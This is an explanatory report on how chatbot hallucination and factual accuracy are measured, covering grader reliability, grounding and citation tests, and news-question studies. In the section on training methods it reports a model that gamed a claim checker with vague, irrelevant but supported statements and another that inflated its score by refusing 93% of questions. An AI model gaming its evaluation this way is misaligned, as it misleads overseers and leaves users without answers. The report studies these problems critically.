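One problem comes from the randomness of model answers. Suppose an older model makes a certain mistake in one of every five attempts at a question. A user flags the mistake, and the question enters the test. The same model, with no improvement, would avoid the mistake in 80% of new attempts. A low rate of repeated errors therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an older model that answers the same questions afresh. Even this comparison could be slightly unfair to Sol if some of the flagged answers were its own, because some questions would then be in the test only because Sol had answered them wrongly.

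Another problem is that users can flag only the errors they notice. The errors people act on are mostly ones they don't notice, so those never enter the test. The test could therefore show a model improving quickly because it makes fewer conspicuous errors, even if it makes plausible ones as often as before.

Users can miss factual errors in chatbot answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked 50 random conversations from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people around the world compared replies from several chatbots. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 of the responses contained factual claims. Nine of those 12 had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user preferred the reply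 with the most mistakes.

Users' knowledge of the subject affected how well they judged the chatbot's answers. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. Another dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda, so a user's report of an error may be wrong.

The figure of 9 in 12 is weak evidence about how common errors are. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, and the models are several generations old. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also spent at most 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they hadn't found a reputable source by then. The nine faulty responses come to only 18% of all 50 conversations.

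### A rate that changed twice in about a day

OpenAI published a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch announcement on September 3, 2026. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked the rate through archived copies of the page. It was 4.2% at both 2:23 p.m. and 3:11 p.m. Eastern time. That afternoon OpenAI withdrew the announcement, for reasons it said were unrelated to the test scores, and then republished it. In a copy from 5:20 p.m., after the page had returned, the rate was 2%. When the article appeared the next evening, the rate was back at 4.2%.

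The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original version and about a fifth in the revised version. Forlini identifies the test only as OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, so the figure could refer to answers with any error or to answers that repeated the flagged error.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular test run. It said its changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of each available model's performance. The explanation is reasonable, but if noise can reach a few points, the published figure is not precise enough to distinguish 2% from 4.2%. Astra's lead over Sol is more credible because it is seven to eight points in either version.

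Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Chance can affect the result more when there are fewer items. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% is about eight errors, and chance alone could move the rate by almost three points in either direction. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about half a point, so chance would not explain a drop to 2%.

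Reuel and Hardy also described how companies can raise their scores by rerunning a test under different conditions. According to a note on OpenAI's page, its scores were "the maximum at any effort", or the best result from any reasoning setting. Someone using ChatGPT at its default setting may get less accurate answers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that figures changed so close to a launch. He said companies should state what changed in the test when they revise a score.

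### How reliable are model graders?

OpenAI used a model grader for all of its rates on ChatGPT conversations. To check the GPT-5 grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This result closely resembles SAFE's, and in both cases the tool's developers decided which judgments were right.

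An agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people judged. Most claims in typical conversations are correct, so two careful judges should agree on nearly all of them. If the grader marked 5% of claims as wrong and people marked fewer, they would disagree on less than 10%. OpenAI's sample therefore probably contained unusually many doubtful claims, and 75% agreement is a better result on those than on typical claims.

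Conversely, a high agreement rate can hide a poor checker. Wang and colleagues tested an early configuration of their own checker on sentences that people had already labelled. It labelled 79% of them correctly but recognised only 16% of the unsupported ones. Those figures imply that about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have been right slightly more often. When the team added a second round of searching for doubtful sentences, overall accuracy rose only to 82%, but the checker caught 52% of the unsupported sentences.

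For this reason, Wang and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. A checker that approves everything or tosses a coin scores 50%. When the small model GPT-4o-mini did the checking, SAFE averaged 54% across three sets of answers and VeriScore averaged 65%. With the much stronger GPT-5.1, VeriScore averaged 64%. These results may somewhat understate the tools' accuracy, because the team was promoting a rival tool and had to match each extracted claim to its original sentence, which introduces errors. Still, they suggest that using a stronger model does not necessarily make a checker more accurate.

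Amatya and colleagues found VeriScore more dependable. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore gave the same verdict as they did on 84% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 between the two people and 0.65 between VeriScore and their shared labels. The comparison favours VeriScore because its score leaves out the claims on which the two people disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

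Most of VeriScore's mistakes in this audit were supported claims that it labeled "not supported". The annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "not supported" labels, so it probably makes models look less accurate than they are. However, the annotators judged only whether the search results supported each claim, so a claim that repeated a web page's error would still have counted as supported. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found chatbots repeating false statistics that had also appeared in reputable sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

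Rejected true claims matter more as models improve. Let e be the true share of wrong claims, c the share of wrong claims that the grader catches, and f the share of correct claims that it rejects by mistake. Then:

measured error rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of them but also rejects 3% of the correct ones. The measured error rate is 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. If a new model halves its errors to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 3.8%, because most of the claims the grader rejects are correct.

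This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's largest improvements. A grader with many false alarms would have kept both models' error rates high, so it could hardly have shown a fivefold difference between them. A grader that misses errors is more worrying. If it misses the same share of both models' errors, the ratio of their rates is still correct. But if the newer model's errors are more plausible, the grader may miss a larger share of them, as users do, and the improvement will look larger than it is.

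### Five training methods put to the test

Developers also use claim-level scores to train models by rewarding answers that score well. Amatya and colleagues examined five published training methods meant to make models more factual. They first tried to reproduce each result in its original setup. Then they applied all five methods to the same small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the original model.

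None of the five reproduced in full. One, called FLAME, made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, but in the new test a model judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's only 38% of the time, compared with 51% in the original.

A test of another method, KnowRL, reproduced its published gain but made the gain look worthless. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the model's score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training, but the score counted only the questions it answered. The trained model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

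On the shared model, no method clearly beat the untrained original at writing long answers. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, because its biographies were about three words long, but its F1@K was below 4%. On a second set of prompts, its answers often contained no claims at all, so its precision was 10% if the researchers scored those answers as zero and 78% if they left them out.

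FactGRPO was the only other method with a significant gain. It raised F1@K on biographies by 1.7 points after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but the gain was not significant at a slightly higher K.

The study also shows how models can learn to score well on a claim checker without answering the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. Web pages support those general claims, so the answer earned 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. In other biographies, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims, or counted "was a community leader" twice. About two-fifths of the long answers, including those from the untrained model, contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the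 prompt.

The researchers then varied the scoring while keeping the answers the same.

| Change in the scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other fact-seeking prompts |
| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 44% to 33% |
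| Use a different model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the grades change on one test |

The first row is probably an overestimate. The filter was a language model, and the two annotators confirmed only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim, so it also discarded relevant material. In the second row, changing the evidence changed the ranking as well as the scores. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia. The third row matters because testers often set K at the median number of claims among the models they are comparing, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower the scores of all the others.

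Amatya and colleagues conclude that the judge, the evidence source and the value of K each affected the results more than any training method did. This holds for the improvements from training, but not for all the losses. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 points and FactGRPO by about 18, and both still did badly under a different judge.

The training methods may still be useful, because the study tested them on the same small model, often with much shorter training runs than the originals, and trained each model only once. The reproduction of FactGRPO used about a tenth of the published training. The findings about scoring are more secure because they come from rescoring existing answers. The scoring problems may be less severe for ChatGPT with web search than for a small model writing about obscure people from memory, since more of ChatGPT's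 claims will have a web page to support them.

Readers of system cards can therefore best judge how reliable a reported difference is by its size. A gap of two or three points between two models could come from the grader, the evidence or the way the answers were split into claims. A 65% fall in the share of wrong claims is much harder to explain that way, provided OpenAI graded both models identically. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside the scores, which would show whether a model made fewer errors because its claims were more accurate or only because it made fewer of them.

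## Whether an answer matches its sources

Claim checkers such as SAFE and VeriScore search the web for evidence. But often the user has already supplied a document or the chatbot has cited its sources. A test can then check whether those sources support the answer without deciding whether the answer is true.

### Answering from a document

Google's FACTS Leaderboard, which opened in December 2025, includes a test of this kind called FACTS Grounding. As Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, outside contractors took documents from the web on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. For each document, they wrote a request that a model could answer at some length from the text. One request is for a summary of the three kinds of complications examined in a French study comparing pregnancies after 40 with those of younger women. The model also receives an instruction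 to use only the document. The contractors avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing, so models fail mostly because they misread or misreport the document.

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then grade each answer as a whole. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the two graders' pass rates, so an answer that only one grader passes counts as half a pass.

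A model could do well on such a test by being vague. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. The same graders therefore also decide whether the answer properly addresses the request, and they fail any answer that doesn't, however well supported it is.

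Google chose the graders by comparing several models' judgments of 320 answers with human judgments. The published scores imply that people judged 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. They also imply the following counts for the current graders and for the three from an earlier version of the test.

| Grader | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
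|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (earlier) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (earlier) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 |

The current graders catch far more ungrounded answers, but they also fail many that people had passed. If they made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose every answer was grounded would score only about 78%. A model with ungrounded claims in about 10% of its answers would score roughly 74%, which was the best Grounding score at launch, so that score doesn't mean that a quarter of the best model's answers were ungrounded. Some of the answers that people passed and the graders failed may contain real errors that people missed. OpenAI and the developers of SAFE both found such errors when they reviewed cases where their own graders disagreed with people.

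Changing the graders greatly affected scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% under the earlier graders. Under the current graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts.

Google DeepMind (2024) used graders from three companies in case a grader favoured answers from its own model family. The two current graders come from Google and OpenAI, and models from those companies had the four highest Grounding scores at launch. Favouritism might have raised those scores, but it can't have been decisive, because OpenAI's o3 (36%) and GPT-5.1 (50%) scored below every Claude model on the list.

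The leaderboard has three other parts. Parametric contains short factual questions that models must answer from memory. Search contains questions that take several steps to look up, and every model gets the same search engine. Multimodal contains questions about images, and the replies are checked against a list of essential facts.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average over all four parts at launch, 68.8%, but it came fourth on Grounding, behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead came from memory (Parametric) and Search. By March 2026, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%, each about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's launch score. Neither score measures grounding, which had not improved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro even though memory and search had.

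### Summarising a supplied text

Some of the lowest published hallucination rates come from a narrower test run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. Vectara gives a model a passage and tells it to write a short summary using only that passage. Vectara's detection program then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding passages that the model declined to summarise.

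In April 2025, the top-ranked model on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* hallucinated in 0.7% of its summaries, which averaged 65 words. The leading models had become hard to tell apart, so Vectara later replaced its 1,000 texts with more than 7,700, many of them longer or more technical. The lowest rate rose to 3.3%, for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

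None of these rates measures how often a model gets an open question wrong. A summariser has all the facts in front of it, but a model asked when someone can claim a pension has to know the rule or find it. Gemini 3 Pro trailed Flash-Lite by ten points on summaries around the time it led the FACTS tests of memory and search.

Errors are also defined differently in the two kinds of test. Suppose a passage describes a meeting in Ottawa, and the summary adds that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The addition is true, but it is an error when the summary is checked against the passage, because the passage does not contain it.

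Leaving refusals out of the count can also lower the hallucination rate considerably. Suppose a model would write faulty summaries for 8 of 100 passages, but declines to summarise 5 of those 8. Its rate falls from 8% to 3.2% (3 of 95). For this reason, Vectara publishes each model's answer rate, and it required an answer rate of at least 95% for its list of the best models. The model in this example would just meet that requirement.

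The detector also adds some uncertainty. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers written from supplied documents and found ample room for improvement. An ordinary language model asked to judge the answers did about as well as the specialised detectors.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

A chatbot that searches the web chooses its own sources, and the links can make its answer look checked. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across the seven models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully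 supported by their sources.

An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), described the method and used 1,200 questions and five models. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page. A third of the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Each model gave a short answer and a list of sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements and compared every statement with every source.

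A statement counted as supported if any of the listed sources backed it. This is a lenient standard, because a user who clicks the link beside a statement may find nothing relevant if the support is in another listed source.

Three doctors judged 284 pairs. The grader matched their majority verdict on 88% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85% on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the grader had marked unsupported, and they agreed with the grader on 105. False alarms therefore explain little of the result, unlike in FACTS Grounding.

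Missing citations may account for most of the unsupported statements. In the earlier version, the sources supported 69% of the statements GPT-4 made with web search, and 54% of its answers were fully supported. But more than 20% of its answers cited no source at all, even though the prompt asked for sources. If those answers were of typical length, they contained about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and only about 13% of the statements in the other answers lacked support. Users can see when a citation is missing, but they have to open a link to find out that it is irrelevant.

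Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by members of the team, gives two examples of links that did not support the answer. In one, GPT-4 said the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. In the other, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a page that covered only a different type. That page could not show whether the dose was right, so the statement was unsupported but not necessarily false.

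GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from Reddit. Wu and colleagues suggest that questions from the public are more varied and sometimes contain a mistaken assumption that the model accepts. Most questions people ask chatbots are probably more like the Reddit ones, so the overall average may be too favourable.

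These models are now several generations old, but in early tests, newer models with web search still made unsupported statements. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of three-round conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, reports hallucination rates of around 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It counts factual claims that the cited sources do not support, and it concentrates on obscure subjects, so rates in everyday use are probably lower. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Chatbots retrieve the wrong article for questions about the news, and lawyers have filed documents citing real cases for points those cases do not contain.

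*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three things a user needs to know about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A working link shows only that the source exists. Wu and colleagues also checked whether sources supported the claims, but a source can fully support a claim and still be inadequate for the user's purpose.

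### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

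In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

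She designed the experiment to show students how web text ends up in a model's training data. But the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and training usually takes months, so the chatbots' April answers more likely came from live web searches. If so, the chatbots found a document and reported its contents, as a grounded system should.

The published accounts do not say how many questions the team asked or what share of answers treated the disease as real, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. A much larger 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, supports this finding. It ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models and found that safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

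A careful grounding check might have caught an answer that cited the preprint, because the preprint contained a statement that it was invented. It would not have caught an answer based on a later peer-reviewed article in which other researchers cited the preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal did not retract that article until March 2026. Suppose FACTS Grounding had supplied the article and asked which emerging conditions it mentions. An answer that included bixonimania would pass, but adding that the disease does not exist would make it fail, because nothing in the article supports the correction.

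### True or false, supported or unsupported

Truth and support combine in four ways, and each kind of test detects different ones.

| The statement is | Example | Grounding or citation check | Comparison with a reference answer | Claim check against the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | A pension age that matches the official page cited | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| True but unsupported | Ottawa as Canada's capital, in a summary of a text that omits it | Fails | Passes | Passes if the search finds evidence |
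| False but supported | Bixonimania as a real disease, citing the journal article | Passes | Fails | Fails only if the search finds better evidence |
| False and unsupported | Air Canada's chatbot on claiming a refund after travel | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |

When a cited source supports a false statement, comparing the chatbot's answer with a reference answer reveals the error only if the test's designers did not rely on the same bad source. Human experts can recognize such an error from their own knowledge, and a dermatologist would probably have been suspicious of bixonimania at once. But unless the experts open the links, they will miss an irrelevant citation attached to a true statement. Users who open the links can find unsupported statements, but a false statement will look correct to them if the linked page supports it.

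A groundedness score therefore can't be converted into an accuracy score. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and the cited sources support 70. Only 10 are false, so at least 20 of the 30 unsupported statements must be true. A user who checked every link would find no support for the 10 false statements if they were all among the unsupported ones, but would accept all 10 if the sources supported them. The accuracy and groundedness scores would be the same in both cases, so only a study that judged each statement on both measures could tell them apart.

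## Questions about the day's news

A model's training data doesn't include this morning's news, so a chatbot has to look it up. Two large studies of how well chatbots do this seem to contradict each other. Suzgun and colleagues found that four of the six chatbots in their news quiz were right more than 90% of the time. Journalists working with the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, instead judged chatbots' written answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them (EBU and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

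### How the quiz worked

Each day, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the chatbots in the test, then wrote 25 questions per service in the language of the articles. Each question asked for one detail, such as a number, a place or a date, and offered five options. The wrong options imitated common reading mistakes, such as crediting a quotation to the wrong person or giving the figure for only part of a total.

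One question asked for the reported budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. The BBC had given it as "less than C$5m ($3.6m; £2.6m)". The options were C$10m, C$3.6m, C$2.6m, C$5m and C$1.5m, so two of the wrong ones were the US dollar and sterling amounts relabelled as Canadian dollars. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two articles that gave the budget as less than C$5m and one that gave it as about $3.6m, and it chose C$3.6m. The reference answer, C$5m, is slightly off because it omits "less than". The team acknowledges several flaws of this kind and scored those questions as written.

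| Chatbot | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash gets about one question in 22 wrong and GPT-5 about one in seven. Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it wrote itself. Suzgun and colleagues estimate this advantage at no more than about one point, but Flash led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points.

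### What the options were worth

When the team removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% to 70–71%, depending on which model graded the answers. The chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. If a model knew a share k of the answers and picked at random among the five options for the rest, its expected score would be:

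score = k + (1 − k) / 5

A score of 87% gives a k of about 84%, so lucky guesses would add only about three points. The options also help a model that gets close to the answer. When a question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 calculated it from the number of licences and an old population figure. It got about 6,050 per 100,000 people, although the two numbers give 6,960. It then chose the nearest option, 6,240, which was correct. Without the options, it would presumably have given a wrong number.

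The graders marked 29–30% of replies wrong, including every reply stating that the model could not find the answer. Such a reply would not mislead anyone, so the share of false answers was somewhat lower.

Gemini 3 Flash lost about 11 points without the options and GPT-5 about 15. If they had lost as much over the full two weeks, they would have scored roughly 84% and 70%. Suzgun and colleagues expect real users to get even less accurate answers, because users' questions are vaguer and rarely mention the date.

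### Most errors came from the search

Three language models sorted the quiz's 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 33%, it had found a source on the right subject that gave a different detail. Retrieval failures therefore accounted for over 70% of the errors. Only 3% of the errors, or 49 of the 12,600 answers, came from misreading the right article.

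The sorting was rough, since all three models chose the same category for only 55% of the errors. A fixed rule settled the 9% on which all three differed. Even if the rule had wrongly assigned all of those to retrieval, retrieval would still account for over 60% of the errors.

Some of the "errors" are debatable. Asked for the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 found viewing figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose five million. This counted as an error because the BBC had written "about six million". The quiz resembles a groundedness test in which the chatbot has to find the document itself, so a chatbot with better information than the BBC can fail it. In a further 9% of the errors, the chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in the wrong form. For example, GPT-5 once submitted the answer letter for India's Ministry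 of External Affairs, then explained that the correct answer was the Cabinet Secretariat.

When the team switched search off, scores on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's score fell the most, from fewer than one error in each day's 25 questions to about 12. Chatbots that could not have read the day's news still got over half the questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories, so background knowledge and the answer options could help a model considerably. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot found the relevant report 95% of the time.

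The chatbots also differed in their access to the BBC, which tells AI companies' web crawlers to stay off its site and has threatened legal action against a company that ignored this. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and the two OpenAI models almost never did. A chatbot could be marked correct using the same fact from another outlet, and Claude scored 90% without citing the BBC, but the scores partly reflect which companies respect the BBC's restrictions.

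### Why Hindi scores were lower

Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, and the models wrote fluent Hindi, so neither a general weakness outside English nor a lack of fluency can explain the gap.

Suzgun and colleagues think searches for Hindi questions often bring up English pages with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%, and a chatbot's wrong answer came from the English figure. Search added 15 points to GPT-5's score in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

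The citations fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, yet it received only 3.1% of the citations, against 2.2% for the Hindi news site Aaj Tak. Two features of the test probably also widened the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots got wrong more often in every language. And the team sent all its questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap without closing it, but the team did not test how a user in India would fare. (Chatbots' answers about elections show a gap in Spanish.)

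### Questions that contain a mistake

People often ask about news they only half remember. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of English news questions, creating a false premise, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. The BBC article had described the nine people who died as six friends and three guides. One option repeated that description, so a chatbot that only matched words would choose it, even though it describes nine people rather than six.

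The team put 100 such questions to four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. Their accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%.

| Chatbot | Final answer right | False premise flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

A chatbot flagged the premise if its written reasoning pointed out or corrected the mistake. Its final answer was right if it avoided the trap, which generally meant choosing the sixth option. These were separate skills. Claude flagged 78 of the 100 mistakes but answered only 46 questions correctly, so on at least 32 questions it noticed the problem and still chose a wrong option. Grok got at least 11 questions right without flagging the mistake, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to its search finding the true facts anyway. Four chatbots are too few to establish how closely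 the two skills are related.

Flagging the mistake in a question is probably more useful to a reader than giving the right answer without comment, which may leave the misunderstanding in place. Someone who learns that the article described the dead, not the survivors, has what they need even if the chatbot then picks the wrong multiple-choice answer.

The researchers invented the mistakes, so the test can't show how often real users make similar ones. If one English question in 20 contained such a mistake, GPT-5's accuracy would fall only from 89% to 85%, but all the extra errors would be in answers to people who were already misinformed.

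Chatbots did better in a later test, which the US broadcaster NPR ran in August 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026).

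Newer models may explain part of the improvement. Widespread propaganda also prompts articles that refute it, which a chatbot can find, whereas nobody had published corrections of the small mistakes that Suzgun and colleagues invented.

A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, partly supports this explanation. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions about viral claims to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing each fact check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane's window for a real photograph, and all three corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models, for example, continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine.

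Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. Google and OpenAI also objected that it had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the consumer products. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But by then, many of Full Fact's articles were already online, where the chatbot could find them.

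Chatbots can also reject a true premise. When Finnish journalists asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested the journalists might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station, on a mission planned to last eight days.

### What the journalists found

The question about the astronauts was one of 30 that the EBU and BBC chose from real searches by news audiences. Others included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity, in 14 languages. A total of 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which chatbot had written them.

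The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- whether its facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether its sources supported its claims
- whether it separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a slant of its own to the broadcaster's reporting
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

Reviewers rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A factual error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

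The published counts allow a comparison of the four chatbots. In this table, factual errors do not include misquotations.

| Share of answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual errors | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

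Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its poor sourcing, though it made the fewest serious factual errors. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything, or linked to the wrong page. In one answer, it attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France, linked to a video from a British newspaper, and did not mention that the Radio France programme was satire.

Out-of-date information was among the most common factual errors. A month after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots still named him as pope in some answers, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. In an example from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer was grounded in a 2023 article, which it reported accurately, but NATO had 32 members by the time Copilot answered.

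Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with one. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation from a union leader and apparently invented two others.

Results also depended heavily on the question. Of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 48% had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers to one asking how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

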